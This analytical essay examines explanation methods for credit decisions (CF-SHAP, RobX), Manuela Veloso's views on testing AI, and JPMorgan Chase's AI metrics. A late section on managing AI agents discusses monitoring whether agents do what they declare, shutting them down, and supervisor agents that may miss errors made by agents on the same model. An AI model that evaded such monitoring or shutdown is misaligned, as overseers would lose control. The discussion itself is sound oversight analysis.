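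The comparison group is often a sample of everyone in the training data. Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, argue that a refused applicant needs to know what separates them from similar people whom the model accepted. Their method, CF-SHAP, compares the applicant with the 100 most similar accepted applicants. It also reports whether the applicant's value for each feature is above or below that group's average, which indicates the direction in which to change it.

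Suppose a lender scores applicants by taking the percentage of their available credit that they use and adding ten points for each recent credit application. It refuses anyone who scores above 80. An applicant who uses 60% and has made three recent applications scores 90 and is refused.

| Comparison group | Average credit use | Average applications | Points due to credit use | Points due to applications |
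|---|---|---|---|---|
| All past applicants | 35% | 4 | +25 | −10 |
| Similar accepted applicants | 55% | 2 | +5 | +10 |

Both groups average 75 points, so both explanations account for the same 15-point difference. When the applicant is compared with everyone, credit use is the whole problem and the number of applications counts in the applicant's favour. The applications matter most when the comparison is with similar people who succeeded. The applicant could get below 80 by waiting until two of the applications no longer count as recent.

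Albini and colleagues tested CF-SHAP on two lending datasets, HELOC (home-equity credit) and Lending Club, and on one of wine quality. They simulated up to 4,000 refused applicants per dataset. Each applicant changed only the few features that the explanation ranked highest, in the suggested directions, until the model accepted them. The researchers counted how often applicants needed smaller changes with CF-SHAP than with ordinary SHAP, and subtracted how often they needed larger ones. The table gives this difference in percentage points against the strongest version of SHAP, which used a comparison group of accepted applicants who did not have to be similar to the refused applicant.

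| Features the applicant may change | HELOC | Lending Club | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −7.8 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 15.3 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 9.8 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 17.1 | 9.7 |

On the lending data, CF-SHAP did worse when applicants could change only one feature and better when they could change several. Some of the gain may come from CF-SHAP tailoring its directions to each applicant, while ordinary SHAP received one set for everyone. The applicants were simulated, and Albini and colleagues acknowledge that real people may respond to explanations quite differently. They did not test whether anyone understood the explanations.

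### When the model changes

CF-SHAP draws on counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for a model to reach another decision. The main objection is that these explanations can be unstable. An applicant who is refused a loan may spend months following the advice, then find that it no longer works because the lender has retrained its model.

In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022) removed a single record from the German Credit dataset, retrained the model and checked whether earlier advice would still lead to approval. About 27% of the suggestions failed for two common methods that look for the smallest change needed for approval.

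Their remedy, RobX, tests each suggestion by scoring 1,000 slightly different versions of the improved applicant. It takes the average score and subtracts the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. An average of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives 0.65. An average of 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.25 gives only 0.50, because some near-identical applicants would fail. If the result is below a chosen threshold, RobX moves the suggestion step by step towards real applicants who pass the test.

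In a harder test, Dutta and colleagues trained a model on half of the data and retrained it on the other half. On HELOC, only 18.7% of the suggestions from one common method, Feature Tweaking, still worked after the retraining. With RobX all of them did, but the average change required of the applicant, summed over all features, rose from 0.19 to 1.55. On German Credit, the share that still worked rose from 55.7% to 92.6%, and the required change rose from 0.13 to 2.17. The required change therefore grew about eightfold on HELOC and almost seventeenfold on German Credit, although Dutta and colleagues call the increase slight.

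A simpler remedy is to look for changes that exceed the approval threshold by a wider margin. When Dutta and colleagues raised the required score from 0.5 to 0.7 for another method, FOCUS, survival on HELOC rose from 29.5% to 92.2%, and the change needed was 0.59, compared with 1.52 under RobX. But the improved applicants looked less like real ones. A lender could also keep a record of its advice and honour it. Dutta and colleagues object that this takes a lot of storage and that two nearly identical applicants could then receive different decisions. Still, only this option would protect applicants from a drastic change in the model. RobX does not attempt that, since advice may need to change when the economy does.

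The problem persists. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) says robustness has "long been problematic" and adds that applicants should not suffer because a firm happens to use one model rather than another that is equally accurate. Vidal and Ferry also warn that explanations can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation.

Stable advice can also explain the original decision poorly. RobX may recommend large changes to someone who narrowly missed approval, because only those would still lead to approval after the model is retrained. That may be good advice for the next application, but it overstates how far the applicant fell short in the last one. A lender using such a method would do better to give the reasons for the refusal separately from the advice.

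## Veloso's statements on responsible use, and the record from practice

Research on explaining refusals assumes that a lender ought to understand its model. In *Optimizing AI*, an undated Global Finance interview from her time at the bank, Veloso argued that regulators should pay more attention to how a model performs in tests. The interview probably predates 2024, because the magazine describes her as a serving Carnegie Mellon professor, while Charter, a publication about the future of work, called her professor emerita that year.

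### Testing before understanding

Veloso told Global Finance that AI needs regulation, because society already protects people by requiring approval for products that scientists and developers make. She thought control would be difficult, since anyone with a computer and cloud access can develop their own algorithms. She said the rules should be "about testing and not necessarily the understanding", and that understanding comes from the testing. She added that there was too little discussion of how to test.

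American lending law entitles a refused applicant to specific reasons. Even if tests show that a model judges 97 applicants in 100 correctly, the lender still doesn't know why the model refused a particular applicant. A bank that reports suspected money laundering must also explain its suspicion. CABBOT, the laundering classifier that Veloso helped design, partly meets this need by giving an investigator the most similar known case.

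The CABBOT experiments also show how a good test result can mislead. The classifier was highly accurate, but the simulated criminals had habits that gave them away, and this became clear only when someone asked how they differed from the honest customers.

The best reply on Veloso's side is that an explanation can be convincing but wrong, and that only testing will reveal the error. Dutta and colleagues retrained the model and tried the advice given to refused applicants again, and so discovered how often that advice fails. Medicines regulators approve some drugs based on trials, although nobody fully knows how the drugs work. Bank supervisors also accept comparison with other models when a model's theory is hard to evaluate.

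This is a good argument about whether a bank should use a model, but it doesn't give a refused applicant a reason. A rule could serve both purposes by requiring lenders to test their explanations. If a lender blames a refusal on high credit use, for example, it should be able to show that lower credit use would have raised the score.

Her worry that anyone can build AI applies less to banks, which supervisors can identify and examine. Some bank models already go through an approval process like the one she describes for other products. JPMorgan Chase says in its annual filing for 2025 that regulators must approve certain risk models before it can use them to calculate how much capital it needs. If they refuse, it may have to hold more capital.

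### Systems that are never finished

Veloso also told Global Finance that it is a mistake to think of AI systems as "done". As an example, she said that a model that decides who gets a loan lacks continuous learning if it keeps making wrong decisions. In Deloitte's *Leveraging the power of AI in finance*, she similarly compared AI to a journey that gets better over time.

This is difficult to combine with model risk management. Reviewers validate a particular version of a model. If the model adjusts itself after every decision, the version in use in June is not the one they examined in January. A bank can instead collect results continuously but release new versions only at intervals, after validating each one. The model then learns more slowly, and each new version may still invalidate the advice the bank gave to earlier applicants.

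Lending also provides one-sided feedback. Suppose a lender approves 1,000 applicants and refuses another 1,000. Fifty of the approved applicants default, and 300 of the refused ones would have repaid. The lender eventually finds out about the 50 but never about the 300, because it didn't lend to them. A model that learns only from these results can correct mistaken approvals but not mistaken refusals. To find the mistaken refusals, the lender would have to approve some applicants it would normally refuse and accept the losses.

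Veloso said in a magazine interview that AI is sometimes biased, "but not if we use the right data and parameters" and if it learns from decisions. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "right". FairWASP, which she co-wrote, requires someone to choose demographic parity over other fairness criteria and to decide how large a gap to tolerate. Even perfect records would not determine those choices. If her "parameters" include such choices, her statement is true but doesn't help anyone make them. This was a short answer, and she is more careful in her papers.

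### People and machines together

According to Veloso, people at banks review and verify "big decisions" because of regulation, while computers have long analysed the millions of credit card applications that arrive each year. But a card refusal may be serious for the applicant even if it is minor for the bank, so it matters who decides which decisions count as big.

At the 2023 Evident AI Symposium, she argued more broadly for combining people and AI. Charter quoted her as saying that people have too much information to evaluate without AI, but also "cannot give up on what we know". The idea resembles the "symbiotic autonomy" of her CoBots, which asked passers-by for help. About three years after joining the bank, she told JPMorgan Chase that people who use AI to make decisions will be more trustworthy.

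Unlike a CoBot in front of a closed door, which plainly needed help, a credit model that wrongly refuses someone gives no sign that a person should step in, because its score looks like any other. The bank therefore has to decide in advance which cases go to a reviewer, such as those close to the approval threshold or unlike anything in the training data.

The reviewer also needs time, information and a reason to look closely. In the earlier illustration of laundering alerts, only about 2% were correct, so an investigator who dismissed every alert unread would be right about 98% of the time but catch no launderers. Researchers could give reviewers the same cases with and without a model's advice to test whether AI improves their decisions. The group's papers on fairness and explanation used public records and simulated applicants, so they don't answer that question.

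### Managing AI agents

Veloso's most recent concern is AI agents. She told Evident in April 2026 that companies are still struggling to manage the data they accumulated through digitisation in the 1990s. Within a few years, she said, they may also face "a significant AI agent management problem". She asked who will know what all the agents are doing, and whether they do what they declare. She also asked how firms will shut down agents that nobody uses or that keep producing wrong results, and how they can trust agents to follow policies and values.

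Veloso proposes having AI control other AI. She said the firms that get ahead will be those that build agents that learn continuously from people and from their own experience so they can supervise other AI.

Some of these problems can be solved without a breakthrough. A bank could keep a register that gives every agent a named owner, a list of permitted actions and an expiry date, after which the agent stops unless the owner renews it. In *Manuela Veloso on how banks can make their AI dreams reality*, published on 2 September 2026, Veloso compared AI to electricity and insisted that it was "not hype". She argued that nobody could have imagined hairdryers, refrigerators or electric cars when electricity was new, and that people will likewise keep devising new uses for AI. If she is right, the register would need frequent revision. New uses also make continued supervision more important and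 complicate her case for regulation by testing, since testers need to know what a system will be used for.

Checking that agents do what they declare is harder. A large number of agents can act faster than people can read the records of their actions, which is the strongest reason for automating some of the supervision. But a supervising agent can also make mistakes, and if it runs on the same model as the agents it watches, it may miss the errors they make. If it learns continuously, the bank again has to validate something that keeps changing. The 2026 supervisory guidance on models excludes agentic AI, so banks have to decide for themselves how to handle these problems.

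They have started to do so. Risk.net reports that Citi obtained 33 American patents in 2026 on how it tests, monitors and shuts down agents, among other things. Risk.net's Japanese edition describes a Barclays research project that reads the "thoughts" of agents built on language models and warns when one is about to do something risky. Neither report shows how well the methods work. Piepszak (2026) writes in *Letter to Shareholders* that JPMorgan Chase has already introduced an assistant that helps employees "take action across the firm".

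### The bank's own list of risks

American listed companies must tell investors each year about the main risks they face. JPMorgan Chase first listed AI as a separate risk in its filing for 2025, according to Raman Jones (2026) in *AI won’t stay in its risk category*.

The bank's description of the risks is broader than Veloso's remarks. JPMorganChase lists inaccurate output, biased output and a lack of transparency as dangers. It attributes such problems to hasty deployment, insufficient testing, poor design and weak controls, as well as bad data. It warns that agents need safeguards to stop them from reaching sensitive data or systems and taking actions there. In a separate passage on models, it concedes that reviews may miss flaws and that staff may not understand the technology they use.

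The filing is also relevant to Veloso's hope of combining human knowledge with AI. The bank warns that relying too much on AI could weaken employees' critical thinking and judgement, which human reviewers are supposed to contribute. It also lists adopting AI too slowly as a risk. Companies write these passages partly to protect themselves against later claims that they hid a danger, so the list is not evidence that any of these harms has occurred.

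### Counting papers

Outside assessments of the group's success rely heavily on Evident's counts of research papers. Evident, a business intelligence start-up, published its first ranking of banks' use of AI in January 2023 and placed JPMorgan Chase first (Kahn, 2023, *JPMorgan Chase tops first-of-its-kind ranking of A.I. progress in banking*). Banks are the obvious customers for such benchmarks, so Evident has a commercial interest in producing rankings that they value.

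JPMorgan's share of AI research output among the banks Evident tracks rose from 30% in 2018 to 45% in 2023, according to Finextra's *JPMorgan Chase dominates AI research in banking*. Banking Exchange's *Banks’ AI Research Output Grew Sevenfold in a Year* gives its 2024 share as 37%, compared with 14% for Capital One. The lower share need not mean that JPMorgan published fewer papers, because other banks were publishing more, and the number of banks publishing AI research rose from 25 to 46 between 2019 and 2024. The banks' yearly output grew sevenfold over five years, according to Finextra's *Two-thirds of banking sector AI research driven by five banks*, not in one year as Banking Exchange's headline states.

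Charter credits the 45% to Veloso's team, but Finextra gives it as the figure for the whole bank. Veloso started alone in July 2018, so most of that year's 30% probably came from other people at the bank. Evident also counted more than 200 AI researchers there, while her group had 115 members in 2024. Her group's share of the papers must therefore be smaller than the bank's, though nobody has published a figure for it.

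A count of papers measures how much a bank publishes. A demonstration on a few worked examples counts as much as a method with proofs and extensive experiments. If a bank keeps its best fraud detector secret, the count leaves it out. Finextra points out that banks use published research to impress potential recruits, partners and shareholders, so they have a reason to publish whether or not the business uses the results.

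Evident's assessment of responsible AI is similarly limited because it relies on public sources. Evident can assess what a bank discloses about its practices, but not how the bank's models affect customers. JPMorganChase advertised its first place for transparency in the 2023 index, which Evident attributed to the bank's efforts on "responsible AI practices".

### Fraud claims, laundering alerts and business value

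The main figures on the results of deployed AI come from the bank itself. In May 2023 its chief information officer, Lori Beer, told investors that AI would deliver $1.5 billion in business value by the end of the year, as Markets Media reported. The bank then had more than 300 uses of AI in production, including some in fraud prevention. The $1.5 billion included new revenue, savings and avoided costs, according to American Banker's *JPMorgan Chase, RBC, Citi score high on Evident's AI maturity index*. Avoided costs depend on an estimate of what the bank would have spent or lost without AI, which outsiders cannot check.

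In a transcript published by JPMorganChase, its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, says that 150,000 people use the bank's internal language-model platform every week and think it saves them four hours a week. The bank does not count those hours in its valuations because it cannot see them in reduced staff numbers.

On 23 February 2026, four days after Veloso announced her departure, the chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, told investors that machine learning had improved revenue and expenses for many years, "particularly in marketing and fraud detection" (JPMorganChase, *2026 Company Update Transcript*, 2026). He gave no figure for fraud in that passage. Six weeks later, Marianne Lake, who runs the consumer bank, reported that the rate of fraud and scam claims had fallen by 21% in a year (Lake, *Letter to Shareholders*, 2026).

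Lake credits the fall to the bank's "ongoing efforts", which include more than AI, and does not separate their effects. The bank has improved its models for detecting suspicious logins. It has also begun blocking risky payments that originate on social media, replacing passwords with passkeys and asking customers to verify some transactions in its app.

The way the bank calculates the rate may also have contributed. According to a footnote to the letter, the figures include transfers between internal accounts only from September 2024, and one type of electronic payment only from April 2024. If the bank compared the calendar years 2024 and 2025, the second year covered more kinds of payment. If customers made 100 claims on a million payments, and the bank then added 200,000 transfers that produced no claims, the rate would fall by 17% even though the bank had prevented no fraud. The letter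 gives neither the underlying rates nor the number of added transfers, so the size of any effect is unknown.

None of these results can be traced to Veloso's group. She told TWIML that eradicating financial crime was the first of the group's goals, but neither Lake nor Piepszak mentions AI Research in her letter. To show the group's contribution, the bank would have to compare a fraud detector's performance with and without a method the group developed.

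The evidence on money laundering is weaker still. Twimbit, a consultancy, credits the bank with a 95% reduction in false alerts, but neither shareholder letter contains such a figure. In the earlier illustration, a reduction of that size would leave about 250 false alerts and 95 correct ones, raising the share of correct alerts from 2% to more than a quarter, provided the detector still caught the same launderers. But a bank can also reduce false alerts by flagging fewer customers, and it may then miss more launderers without finding out.
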